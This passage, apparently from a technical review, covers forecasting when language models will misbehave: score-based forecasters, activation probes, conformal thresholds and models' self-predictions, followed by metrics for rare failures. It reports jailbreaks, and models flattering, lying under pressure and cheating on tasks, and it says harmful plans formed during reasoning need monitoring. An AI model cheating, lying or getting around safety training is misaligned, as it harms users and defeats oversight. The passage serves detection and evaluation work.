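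Every response counted as a separate training example, which made 28,470 examples per model. The training method was XGBoost, which builds a long series of small decision trees. Each tree here sorted prompts using at most three yes-or-no tests on their features, and each new tree corrected some of the error that the earlier ones had left. After 120 trees, the method converts the total into a score $g$ between 0 and 1. Training looks for scores that make the observed outcomes as probable as possible. A prompt with $k$ failures in five responses adds

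$$-k\log g-(5-k)\log(1-g)$$

to the quantity that training minimizes, and this term is smallest when $g=k/5$. But such small trees cannot fit every prompt separately. A prompt's score therefore depends mostly on how often the model failed on prompts with similar features, and two prompts with five clean responses each can get very different scores.

A forecaster should not be trained on the results for the prompts it scores. Broadwater and Broadwater divided the prompts into five groups, trained on four and scored the fifth, then repeated this until every prompt had a score. To guard against data leakage, they kept all prompts with the same intent in the same group. They then checked the ranking against the separate run of 150 responses per prompt, which was not used in training.

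Qwen 2.5 7B failed at least once in the longer run on 16.0% of the 4,923 apparently safe prompts. Among the tenth of prompts with the highest scores, it failed on 40.8% (201 of 493), which is 2.54 times the overall rate (95% confidence interval 2.30 to 2.81). Gemma 3n E4B failed on 3.8% overall and 7.1% of the top tenth, or 1.87 times the overall rate (1.34 to 2.36). The top tenth contained 25.4% of the apparently safe prompts that Qwen failed on and 18.7% of those that Gemma failed on, while a random tenth would contain about 10%.

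For Qwen, testing the top-scoring tenth of prompts took about 74,000 responses and found 201 of the 790 hidden failures. Finding that many by random selection would have taken about 188,000 responses. The other 589 failures were outside the top tenth, so a low score does not show that a prompt is safe.

Gemma's lower lift may reflect a shortage of failing examples. At the failure rates recorded in the first run, the training data contained about 2,100 failing responses for Qwen and about 180 for Gemma. The same grader judged both runs, so checking the ranking against the longer run does not reveal the grader's consistent mistakes.

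Broadwater and Broadwater repeated the exercise with Qwen on the 313 StrongREJECT prompts, using five responses per prompt and then 20 more. This produced too few hidden failures for a useful test. Without safety instructions, the top tenth contained three of the 21 hidden failures, compared with about two expected by chance.

### How much the machine learning adds

Much simpler rules found nearly as many hidden failures. One rule takes the 20 prompts whose embeddings are closest to the new prompt's and counts how many failed in the five-response run. Another measures how similar the new prompt is to the five most similar prompts that failed. Both rules only look up past results, so they require no training. The table shows how many hidden failures each method found when testers could follow up only a tenth of the apparently safe prompts.

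| Ranking method | Qwen, 493 prompts | Lift | Gemma, 561 prompts | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice (expected) | 79 | 1.00 | 21 | 1.00 |
| Longest prompts first | 65 | 0.82 | 35 | 1.64 |
| Logistic regression, embedding and wording | 129 | 1.63 | 33 | 1.54 |
| Failures among 20 nearest prompts | 183 | 2.31 | 39 | 1.82 |
| Similarity to five nearest failing prompts | 190 | 2.40 | 36 | 1.68 |
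| XGBoost, wording only | 196 | 2.48 | 24 | 1.12 |
| XGBoost, embedding only | 193 | 2.44 | 37 | 1.73 |
| XGBoost, embedding and wording | 201 | 2.54 | 40 | 1.87 |
| XGBoost, all 1,819 features | 198 | 2.50 | 44 | 2.06 |

On Gemma, the main forecaster beat the 20-neighbor rule by a single prompt. Broadwater and Broadwater did not test any of these differences for statistical significance, and they treat the comparison of feature sets as exploratory. The safest reading is that failures cluster among similar prompts, and almost any method that uses this fact will do fairly well. Similarly, Graves and colleagues found that the crude rule that faults recur in the same modules was hard to beat in telephone software.

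The useful features also varied between the models. The 35 measurements of wording were almost enough on their own for Qwen but almost useless for Gemma. Prompt length was a good predictor for Gemma, but for Qwen both the longest and the shortest prompts had fewer hidden failures than average. A developer who uses one of these shortcuts has to check it again on each model.

Nobody calibrated the scores, so they are good only for ranking.

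### Labels for harm and labels for failure

Scoring prompts with an existing detector of harmful requests avoids the need for graded responses, but it can predict misbehavior badly. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) compared harmfulness scores with the success of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It found that a score that was good at recognizing harmful intent could rank the prompts in the opposite order to their success. A plausible explanation is that models refuse obviously harmful requests most reliably, and that the disguises that make a jailbreak work also make it look less harmful.

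A forecaster can also get model-specific information from the input text without using graded responses as features. In *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025) used the probability that a language model assigns to each token of the input. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability, so an unexpected word has a high surprisal. They tested whether patterns in surprisal could predict errors on idioms, figurative language and other inputs whose meaning depends on context. The method beat standard baselines on five data sets. Surprisal within particular phrases was most useful for larger models, while the pattern across the whole input worked better for smaller ones. All of these errors were misunderstandings, so the results don't show whether unusual wording also predicts harmful behavior.

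### Training a probe on activations

Each layer of a language model computes a new list of numbers, called activations, for every token, using the numbers for earlier tokens. The activations at the last token of the prompt can therefore contain information about the whole request before the model produces any output. A probe is a small classifier that uses these activations to predict what the model will do.

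Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. They took the activations $h$ at the last input token from layer 18 and trained a linear probe. For a behavior that either happens or does not, such a probe computes

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

where $w$ contains one weight for each activation and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ so that $\hat p$ is high for prompts where the behavior occurred and low for the rest. The labels came from the model's finished answers. Ashok and May chose behaviors that a program can identify from the text, such as refusing to answer or breaking a required format, so they did not need people to label anything.

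Fewer than 1,000 examples were often enough to train a probe. Running the probe adds almost no computation, since the model computes the activations anyway. Probes trained on tokens from the first quarter of a question did little better than chance, but accuracy jumped for tokens near the end. In a comparison of Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, probes worked better on larger models.

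The result most relevant to misbehavior is that a warning system built on the probes reduced successful jailbreaks by 91%, according to the NeurIPS version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*. An operator would also need to know how many harmless requests the system stops, because a system that refused every request would prevent every jailbreak.

Probes are already moving into commercial systems, though usually for purposes other than predicting misbehavior. Companies commonly screen requests and responses with a second model, which adds delay and expense. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google, develops probes as a cheaper way to catch misuse. These probes detect a user's attempt to misuse the model but don't predict whether the model would comply.

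### Deciding when a probe is confident enough

Probes make mistakes, so Ashok and May let theirs abstain when its confidence is too low, and the system then waits for the model's actual answer. They set the confidence threshold using ideas from conformal prediction, a family of methods that turns a classifier's scores into predictions with a guaranteed error rate.

The standard version starts with $n$ calibration prompts that played no part in training. For each one, the developer computes

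$$s_i=1-\hat p_i(\text{what the model actually did}),$$

which is large when the probe gave the true outcome a low probability. To allow an error rate of $\alpha$, the developer sorts these numbers from smallest to largest and takes the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the cutoff, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new prompt, the method keeps every outcome whose $s$ is no larger than the cutoff. It might keep "comply", "refuse", both or neither.

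With 99 calibration prompts and $\alpha=0.1$, the cutoff is the 90th smallest value. If the new prompt comes from the same source as the 99, its $s$ is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the cutoff, in which case the method keeps the true outcome. The argument works even if the probe is poor, because a poor probe produces a high cutoff, so the method keeps both outcomes more often.

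The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration prompts and the new prompt were equally likely to arrive in any order. In practice, the new inputs have to resemble the calibration inputs. A new kind of customer can break that assumption, and so can an attacker who searches for prompts on which the probe is wrong. Ashok and May found in experiments that their probes often worked on data sets absent from training, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

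The guarantee is also an average over all prompts, which makes it weak when failures are rare. If a model misbehaves on 5% of prompts, predicting "safe" every time is correct 95% of the time but catches no failures. A developer can avoid this by calibrating on failing prompts alone. The probe is then guaranteed to flag at least 90% of new failing prompts on average, although there is no limit on false alarms. Calibration requires at least nine failing prompts, and many more for a stable cutoff.

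In an earlier version of the paper, Ashok and May used a simpler procedure than the standard one. They looked for the lowest confidence threshold at which at least 90% of the probe's predictions on held-out prompts were correct. Suppose the probe is at least 80% confident on 400 of 1,000 held-out prompts and gets 360 of those right. If every lower threshold gives less than 90% accuracy, the threshold is 80% and the probe abstains on the other 600. The standard proof does not cover this rule because its guarantee applies to all prompts together, not to the confident predictions alone. The observed accuracy can also be off by chance. With only 40 confident predictions, an observed accuracy of 90% has a standard error of almost five percentage points.

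That version reports how often the probe was confident enough to make a prediction. For 83% of the requests in WildJailbreak, a collection of malicious and harmless requests, the probe predicted whether the model would refuse. On two collections that mix answerable and unanswerable questions, it made predictions in 44% and just over 15% of cases. More than 90% of these predictions were correct. Coverage on WildJailbreak may have been high partly because the task was easy. The model had instructions to refuse malicious requests, so a probe could do well by recognizing malice. Overall accuracy can also hide mistakes on the dangerous cases, which are the malicious requests that the model answers anyway.

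Other behaviors were harder to predict. When the model had to answer in JSON, a structured data format, the probe made predictions for just over 8% of prompts on two data sets and none on a third. Accuracy fell as low as 84%, below the 90% target. For low-confidence answers, the probe typically made predictions about 4% of the time.

The probes almost completely failed to predict whether the model would choose the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Ashok and May suggest that a linear probe can use only information already in the activations. A model that has learned a false fact may process the question exactly as it would if the fact were true. The same problem could arise with misbehavior that depends on something outside the model, such as whether a confidently stated citation exists.

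### Predicting whether an answer will be correct

Probes can predict some errors, however. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would solve mathematics and programming problems. These probes predict correctness rather than misbehavior, but correctness is easy to check automatically, so the experiments cover more models and show more clearly what affects a probe's accuracy.

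The researchers collected 50 answers per problem from the smaller models and five from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that can reason for a short, medium or long time before it answers. From these they computed two kinds of label, the share of answers that were correct and whether the most common of five answers was correct. They then trained a separate linear probe for every layer and for several tokens at the end of the prompt, and used validation data to choose the best one. Finally, they used Platt scaling to adjust the probe's outputs to match observed frequencies.

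For comparison, they trained two predictors on the problem's text. One used only its length, and the other used TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives more weight to words that are rare in other texts. The table shows AUROC for predicting whether the most common answer to a mathematics problem was correct.

| Model | Problems solved | Probe | TF-IDF | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
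| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.3% | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 76.3% | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82.7% | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, short reasoning | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, long reasoning | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The probe beat both text baselines in every row, but its advantage was less consistent elsewhere. On programming problems, the best probe reached 0.91, but TF-IDF reached as high as 0.86. When Qwen2.5-1.5B answered each mathematics problem once, always choosing its most probable next token, problem length predicted success better than the probe did (0.73 against 0.68).

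These results are hard to reconcile with the near-random predictions that Ashok and May reported. This may be because Ashok and May used a fixed layer, while Lugoloobi and colleagues searched for the best one. The tasks also differed, and difficulty may be easier to recognise in a mathematics problem than in a question about an obscure fact. But Lugoloobi and colleagues cite work by Cencerrado and colleagues in which predictions were better on factual questions than on mathematics. Nobody has yet separated the effect of the task from that of the probe.

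Lugoloobi and colleagues used these predictions to send each problem to whichever of five model configurations offered the best balance of expected success and cost. On one collection of math problems, this matched the accuracy of the strongest configuration at about 70% lower cost.

### What happens when the model reasons first

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so a probe applied to the prompt has to predict the outcome of that reasoning before it starts. When GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, it solved more problems, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64.

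The size of that fall is uncertain. Each AUROC is an average over three test sets, one of which had only 30 problems. With long reasoning, the model solved 28 of them, so if the three sets were weighted equally, a third of the final AUROC depends on two failures. A separate test on 2,975 school competition problems is more convincing. It measured the rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the model's success rates, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. The correlation fell from 0.58 with short reasoning to 0.50 and then 0.40 as the reasoning got longer.

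The text baselines also became less accurate. On the competition problems, TF-IDF's correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.25, so some of the decline probably has nothing to do with activations. With more reasoning, the model failed less often, and five answers per problem are too few to measure small differences between success rates. On programming problems, where longer reasoning barely improved the model's results, the probe's AUROC stayed between 0.67 and 0.71.

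A more flexible probe, a small neural network, recovered some of the loss in the first test, with an AUROC of 0.76 for long reasoning. But it did much worse than the linear probe in the test on competition problems, with a correlation of 0.11, so making the probe more complex does not reliably solve the problem.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) adds evidence from a different task, predicting which answer a model will give, whether or not it is correct. On all but one data set, probes applied before the reasoning were considerably less accurate for GPT-OSS-20B than for models without this kind of reasoning training. The proposed explanation is that reasoning models work out most answers during the reasoning, so the probe runs before the information exists.

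Some decisions seem to form earlier. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) found that, before any visible reasoning began, linear probes could predict whether two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call an external tool. Shifting the activations along the direction the probe had identified could also change the decision. A probe on the prompt may catch misbehavior too if the model decides on it this early, but it will probably miss a harmful plan that the model reaches only after pages of reasoning. To catch such plans, the operator will need to monitor the reasoning as well.

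### Asking the model what it will do

The owners of the strongest models rarely give outsiders access to activations. An outsider can still describe a request to the model and ask how it would respond. Gondil (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* with 300 requests on sensitive topics, from clearly safe to clearly harmful, plus two paraphrases of each. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a new conversation, with no record of its prediction.

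Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted its own behavior correctly 95.7% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 88.9% for GPT-5.2 and 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B. Accuracy was much lower on requests that a model refused in some versions and answered in others, with Sonnet 4.5 right just under 80% of the time and GPT-5.2 about two thirds of the time.

Easy cases account for much of the high overall figures. The models refused 0.3% of the requests that Gondil had labeled borderline and 57% of those labeled "likely harmful". A rule could predict refusal for the two most harmful categories and compliance for the rest, using no information from the models. If the models also answered all the safer requests and refused all the clearly harmful ones, this rule would be right about 93% of the time.

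In 60 of its 63 errors, Sonnet 4 answered a request it had predicted it would refuse. Errors were most common among the "likely harmful" requests, so an operator who relied on the model's predictions would be wrong most often where a mistake could do harm. Some of the 60 answers may have been acceptable, however.

Self-reported confidence helped with some models. Sonnet 4.5 gave the highest confidence rating 85% of the time, and it was right in 98.3% of those cases. Llama was right in only 76.3% of the cases where it gave the highest rating, which is worse than its overall accuracy. GPT-5.2 gave the highest rating in 80% of the cases it got wrong.

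*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), a broader test, gives less reason for optimism. It compared models' self-predictions with their measured behavior in nine evaluations, which covered behaviors including bias, flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on tasks. The models included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model predicted how often it would behave in a certain way under different conditions. For example, it predicted how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user objected, for each of several school subjects. Failure rates for groups of prompts like these should be easier to predict than the outcome of a single prompt.

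The average correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.04 when the models saw only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. But asking the same models how "capable AI agents in general" would behave gave a correlation of 0.28, so there was no sign that their predictions about themselves drew on information specific to each model. The large frontier models predicted no better than the smaller ones. Asking about the model itself also biased the predictions for harmful behaviors, giving rates 15 percentage points lower than asking about AI agents in general.

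The best predictor in the comparison was the average measured behavior of the other models, with a correlation of 0.53. The correlation was 0.89 for cheating on tasks, so situations that led one model to cheat usually led the others to cheat too. A developer with test results from other models could therefore use them as features in a predictor for a new model. They would help least with behavior that varies from model to model, such as whether AI agents follow a company's policies, where the correlation in one test was −0.09.

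## Scoring a predictor when failures are rare

A forecaster's test results can look excellent simply because failures are rare, whichever features it uses. Suppose a model answers one million inputs once each and fails on 100 of them, and a forecaster flags in advance 90% of the failing inputs and 1% of the safe ones.

| | Failed | Did not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
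| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged inputs failed, so precision is 0.9%. Yet the AUROC could easily be above 0.99. If the scores of failing and safe inputs follow bell curves of equal width, the predictor's true and false positive rates imply an AUROC of about 0.995. AUROC is the probability that a random failing input scores higher than a random safe one, so it isn't affected by there being 9,999 safe inputs for every failing one.

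Accuracy, the share of inputs classified correctly, is even less helpful. The forecaster is 99.0% accurate, but predicting that no input will cause a failure would be 99.99% accurate and catch no failures.

Officials in Toronto used an AI tool to predict when public beaches would be safe for swimming. According to *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools*, the developer claimed an accuracy of over 90%, but the beaches stayed open on most of the days when the water was unsafe. A tool can be this accurate and still miss most unsafe days if those days are rare. For example, if the water is unsafe one day in ten, a tool that always predicts "safe" is 90% accurate.

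The effect of rarity is easiest to see in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. With base rate $\pi$, recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$,

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{R}{F}.$$

A flag from this forecaster multiplies the odds of failure by $0.90/0.01 = 90$ at any base rate, but the probability that a flagged input causes a failure still depends on the base rate.

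| Base rate | Precision with 90% recall and 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 90.9% |
| 1% | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% |

Safety benchmarks produce failures far more often than ordinary use does. On a test set like AIRBench, where Qwen failed in 7.5% of responses, a forecaster with these error rates would have a precision of 88%. A developer who quoted that figure for everyday traffic could overstate precision by a factor of 100. At a base rate of one failure in 10,000 responses, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000 for half of the flags to be correct.

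A precision of 0.9% can still be useful for testing. The lift is 89, so testers who check only flagged inputs find one failure per 112 inputs, compared with one per 10,000 if they choose at random. But an operator who refuses every flagged request would turn away 9,999 harmless ones to prevent 90 failures, which may be unacceptable.

### The dispute over precision

Defect prediction researchers argued about exactly this in 2007. In *Data Mining Static Code Attributes to Learn Defect Predictors*, Menzies, Greenwald and Frank trained predictors on NASA software, using measurements of the code such as its length and complexity. On average, their predictors found 71% of the defective modules and wrongly flagged 25% of the clean ones. They did not report precision. If 7% of modules are defective, those averages give

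$$\frac{0.71\times0.07}{0.71\times0.07+0.25\times0.93}\approx 18\%.$$

Zhang and Zhang calculated the missing figures for each data set and published them in a comment the same year. Gray, Bowes and colleagues report in *Further Thoughts on Precision* that Zhang and Zhang found precision between 2.02% and 31.55% on seven of the eight data sets and concluded that the predictors were "not satisfactory for practical use". Zhang and Zhang wanted researchers to report recall with precision instead of with the false-positive rate.

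Menzies, Dekhtyar and colleagues (2007) replied that when clean modules greatly outnumber defective ones, raising recall often requires accepting lower precision, and that low-precision detectors are useful in many fields. In a later paper, Menzies and other colleagues called precision "highly unstable" when the target is rare.

The worst case was a data set called PC2, in which only 23 of 5,589 modules were defective. The predictor found 72% of them with a false-positive rate of 14%. Gray and colleagues reconstruct the approximate counts:

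| | Defective | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 17 | 779 | 796 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 4,787 | 4,793 |
| Total | 23 | 5,566 | 5,589 |

These counts support both sides. About 98% of the flags were false alarms, which a reader couldn't work out from the recall and false-positive rate without the base rate. But the flagged modules were 14% of the total and contained 74% of the defective ones, a lift of 5.2. If checking a module takes little effort and missing a defect does serious harm, the flagged modules are a good place to start looking.

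Precision changes with the base rate, so it is a poor way to compare predictors tested on different data sets. This is an advantage for someone using a predictor on one particular population, because the number of false alarms depends on the base rate. Small counts make both precision and recall uncertain. For example, finding 17 of 23 defective modules gives a 95% confidence interval for recall of roughly 54% to 87%.

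More damagingly, Gray and colleagues observe that anyone who sorted the PC2 modules by length and flagged the longest 796 would have got the same four counts. Something similar was true of two more of the eight data sets. Exposing this took a comparison with a simpler rule, because reporting precision or the false-positive rate would not have revealed it.

Whether low precision is tolerable depends on who has to deal with the false alarms. Hundreds of American hospitals used a tool from the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools* reports that 88% of its alerts were false, which added to the medical staff's workload. Its precision was therefore 12%, far higher than the precision on PC2. Looking back in 2025, Menzies wondered whether such algorithms should aim to give "weak hints" about a project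 instead of predictions. A weak hint can help a developer decide where to sample more responses, but it is usually not enough for an operator deciding whether to refuse a customer.

### Changing the mix of training examples

Rarity also causes problems during training. Many classifiers flag an input only if its estimated probability of failure is above 50%. When one input in 10,000 fails, hardly any input is that likely to fail, so even a well-trained classifier may flag nothing.

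Class rebalancing, a common response to rare failures, changes the training data so that failures make up about half of it. Undersampling discards safe examples at random, which loses some useful information. Oversampling repeats the failing examples, which can lead the forecaster to learn the quirks of a few cases. SMOTE creates artificial failing examples that resemble the real ones and also discards some of the safe ones.

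In *The Impact of Class Rebalancing Techniques on the Performance and Interpretation*, Tantithamthavorn, Hassan and Matsumoto (2018) tried these methods on 101 defect data sets with seven kinds of classifier. In 64% of the data sets, fewer than 30% of the modules were defective. They rebalanced only the training data and left the test data unchanged, which is necessary for the results to describe real use.

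Rebalancing mostly raised recall and lowered precision. In the most extreme cases, recall rose by 69 percentage points and precision fell by 57. In the preprint by Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, recall rose on average by 18 points with undersampling, 10 with SMOTE and 7 with oversampling. The gains were largest where fewer than 20% of the modules were defective.

Rebalancing the data with the standard methods barely changed AUROC, by between −0.8 and 0.5 percentage points for the middle half of the predictors. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues concluded in the preprint that rebalancing has no effect on AUROC, but they corrected this in the published version because tuning one of SMOTE's settings on each data set improved AUROC substantially. With the standard methods, the predictors ranked modules about as well as before but gave them higher scores. The researchers flagged every module that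 scored above 0.5, so the higher scores led them to flag more modules. A developer could probably get much of the same increase in recall by lowering the threshold instead of rebalancing the data.

Higher scores are no longer honest probabilities. Suppose a developer keeps every failing example and a random fraction $\beta$ of the safe ones. Among inputs whose true failure probability is $p$, the training data now contain $p$ failures for every $\beta(1-p)$ safe examples. A perfectly trained forecaster would therefore give these inputs the score

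$$q=\frac{p}{p+\beta(1-p)}.$$

Solving for $p$ recovers the true probability:

$$p=\frac{\beta q}{\beta q+1-q}.$$

The developer multiplies the forecaster's odds by $\beta$. If the developer instead includes each failing example $c$ times, the same formula works with $\beta = 1/c$.

In the example of a million inputs, balancing the data means keeping 100 of the 999,900 safe examples, so $\beta$ is about 0.0001. A score of 50% then corresponds to a true probability of 0.01%, which is the base rate. Scores of 90% and 99% correspond to true probabilities of 0.09% and 0.98%.

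Without the correction, a forecaster trained on the balanced data would give the flagged inputs a score of 98.9% and the others 9.2%. Across all million inputs, those scores add up to about 101,000 predicted failures, while the corrected scores add up to 100, the actual number.

The correction leaves the order of the inputs unchanged, so AUROC stays the same. It is exact only if the developer chose at random which safe examples to discard or which failing examples to repeat. SMOTE doesn't meet that condition because it creates artificial examples. The formula also can't fix scores that were wrong for other reasons, such as overfitting, so the developer should check the corrected probabilities on data with the natural failure rate.

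Rebalancing also changes which features seem important. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues ranked the features each predictor relied on, before and after rebalancing. For neural networks, only 23% to 34% of the top-ranked features after rebalancing had also been top-ranked before. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, the share was 68% to 71%. A developer who wants to know why certain prompts make a model fail should train the predictor on the original data.

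### F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient

Researchers often want a single number that combines precision and recall. The most popular is F1, their harmonic mean. With TP for flagged failures, FP for false alarms, FN for missed failures and TN for safe inputs left unflagged,

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

F1 comes from research on search engines, where nobody cares how many millions of irrelevant pages the engine left out. It therefore makes no use of TN. The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, uses all four counts:

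$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FN\cdot FP}{\sqrt{\text{flagged}\cdot\text{unflagged}\cdot\text{failing}\cdot\text{safe}}}.$$

The words under the root stand for the total number of inputs of each kind. MCC is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for guessing and negative for predictions worse than guessing. *Assessing Software Defection Prediction Performance* (Yao and Shepperd, 2020) uses three small examples to show how the two can disagree.

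| TP | FP | FN | TN | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 85 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0.52 | −0.10 |

The predictor in the top row is guessing. The one in the middle row clears 85 of the 90 clean modules but has the same F1. The one in the bottom row does worse than guessing, yet has the highest F1 of the three.

To see how much this matters in practice, Yao and Shepperd collected published experiments that reported both F1 and MCC, and compared every pair of predictors tested on the same data. The two measures disagreed about which predictor was better in 23% of 4,017 pairs from eight studies. Yao and Shepperd (2021), in *The impact of using biased performance metrics on software defect prediction research*, extended the search to 38 studies and found disagreement in 21.95% of 12,471 pairs. They estimate that about 800 defect prediction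 studies had used F1 in the preceding five years.

Many of these reversals concerned small differences. In the earlier set of studies, Yao and Shepperd found disagreement in 34% of the pairs with the smallest gaps in F1 and 14% of those with the largest. They expected disagreement to be more common when defects were rare, but found a weak relationship in the opposite direction.

Yao and Shepperd treat the reversed results as errors, which assumes that MCC is correct, and that is debatable when failures are rare. When nearly every input is safe, MCC is very close to the geometric mean of precision and recall, $\sqrt{\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}$, so it hardly depends on TN either. F1 then differs from MCC mainly by being closer to the lower of precision and recall.

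Suppose a second forecaster flags only 100 of the million inputs, and five of them fail. Its precision and recall are both 5%.

| | Flagged | Failures found | Precision | Recall | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 10,089 | 90 | 0.9% | 90% | 0.018 | 0.089 |
| Second forecaster | 100 | 5 | 5% | 5% | 0.050 | 0.050 |

The second forecaster has the higher F1 and the first has the higher MCC. Either could be the better choice, depending on how many inputs a team can check. A team that can check 10,000 would want the first, while one that can check only 100 might want the second. Before choosing the second, though, that team should see how well the first forecaster does on the 100 inputs it scores highest.

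The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) also depends on the base rate. A predictor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate has an MCC of 0.89 when half of the inputs fail, but 0.089 when one in 10,000 does. An MCC measured on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to performance in ordinary use.

### Curves over every threshold

F1 and MCC both measure a predictor's performance at one threshold, which the developer may later change. A precision-recall curve covers every threshold by plotting precision against recall as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. Random ranking gives a flat line at the base rate, here 0.01%, so a curve that looks low can still be a large improvement over random ranking.

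Gray and colleagues prefer this curve to the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate and whose area is the AUROC. Suppose a developer improves the first forecaster so that it still catches 90% of failures but flags only 0.1% of safe inputs. False alarms drop from 9,999 to about 1,000, and precision rises from 0.9% to 8.3%. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, AUROC rises only from 0.995 to 0.999, a change many readers would ignore. In one large comparison of 22 defect classifiers that Gray and colleagues cite, the AUROCs of the top 17 were not statistically distinguishable. They suggest repeating the comparison with precision-recall curves.

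In a preprint, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues instead recommend AUROC as the standard measure because rebalancing and the rarity of failures hardly affect it. That makes AUROC useful for comparing the same forecaster on test sets with different shares of failures. When deciding whether to use a forecaster at all, this insensitivity is a drawback, and the part of the precision-recall curve covering the highest-scored inputs is more informative.

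### Scoring the probabilities themselves

None of these measures shows whether inputs given a 1% probability of failure actually fail about 1% of the time. The Brier score does take probabilities into account, but it is hard to interpret when failures are rare. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues describe 0.25 as the score of random guessing, which is what a forecaster gets by always predicting 50%. In the example of a million inputs, a forecaster that always predicts 0% gets 0.0001, which seems close to the perfect score of 0 even though the forecaster has no information about which inputs will fail.

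Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, averaged over all inputs. Broadwater and Broadwater's training method minimized the same quantity. When a failure occurs, the penalty is 4.6 for a forecast of 1% and 9.2 for a forecast of 0.01%. Under the Brier score, the penalties for the same two forecasts are almost equal, at 0.98 and 0.9998.

The table compares three forecasts for the million inputs. The informed forecast gives each flagged input a 0.89% chance of failure, which is the true average for flagged inputs, and gives every other input a 0.001% chance.

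| Forecast | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% for every input | 0.0001000 | infinite |
| 0.01% for every input | 0.0001000 | 0.00102 |
| 0.89% if flagged, 0.001% otherwise | 0.0000992 | 0.00064 |

The informed forecast improves the Brier score by less than 1% and log loss by 37%, so log loss is much better at showing whether a forecaster has learned anything when failures are rare. It is best reported as a percentage improvement over a constant forecast of the base rate, since the raw number means little by itself.

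The weakness of log loss is that a few inputs can dominate the average. If a forecaster gives an input a one-in-a-million chance of failing and the grader wrongly records a failure, that mistake adds 13.8 to the total loss, as much as about 13,500 ordinary inputs add under the constant forecast. Anyone comparing two forecasters by log loss should first check the labels of the inputs with the largest losses.

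With so many measures available, it is hard to justify relying on only one. *On the Use of Evaluation Measures for Defect Prediction Studies* examined 111 papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that more than half used either a single measure or a set of measures likely to be misleading on this kind of data.

### Failures found for the effort spent

Using precision assumes that every flagged item takes the same effort to check. This is wrong for software, because a file of 2,000 lines takes much longer to inspect than one of 100. The predictor that flags the longest modules in PC2 finds many defects partly because inspectors have to read so much code.

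Effort-aware measures count defects found per line inspected. *Benchmarking cross-project defect prediction approaches with costs metrics* (Herbold, 2018) uses one in which a tester inspects files in order of their scores until they have read 20% of the code. The measure is the share of all defects that are in those files. Inspecting files in random order would find about 20% of the defects.

A tester who wants to do well on this measure should rank files by expected defects per line. Suppose a file of 2,000 lines has a 60% chance of containing a defect and a file of 100 lines has a 10% chance. The short file ranks first, even though it is less likely to be defective, because it has one expected defect per 1,000 lines, compared with one per 3,333 for the long file.

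Scoring predictors by effort and cost can overturn earlier conclusions. Herbold tested 26 published methods for predicting defects in one project from data on others. Their ranking by effort and cost did not correlate with an earlier ranking by AUROC, MCC and two measures similar to F1. When a missed defect cost 15 times as much as a needless check, almost none of the methods did significantly better than flagging everything. That last result reflects how common defects were, with 34% of files defective in one collection and 17% in the other. If only one input in 10,000 caused a failure, checking everything would be a very poor strategy at the same cost ratio.

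Results from industry have been more encouraging. Menzies cites a predictor at a telecommunications company that found 87% of defects and cut inspection effort by 72%. If both figures describe the same inspections, the company found defects about three times as fast as it would have by reading code at random.

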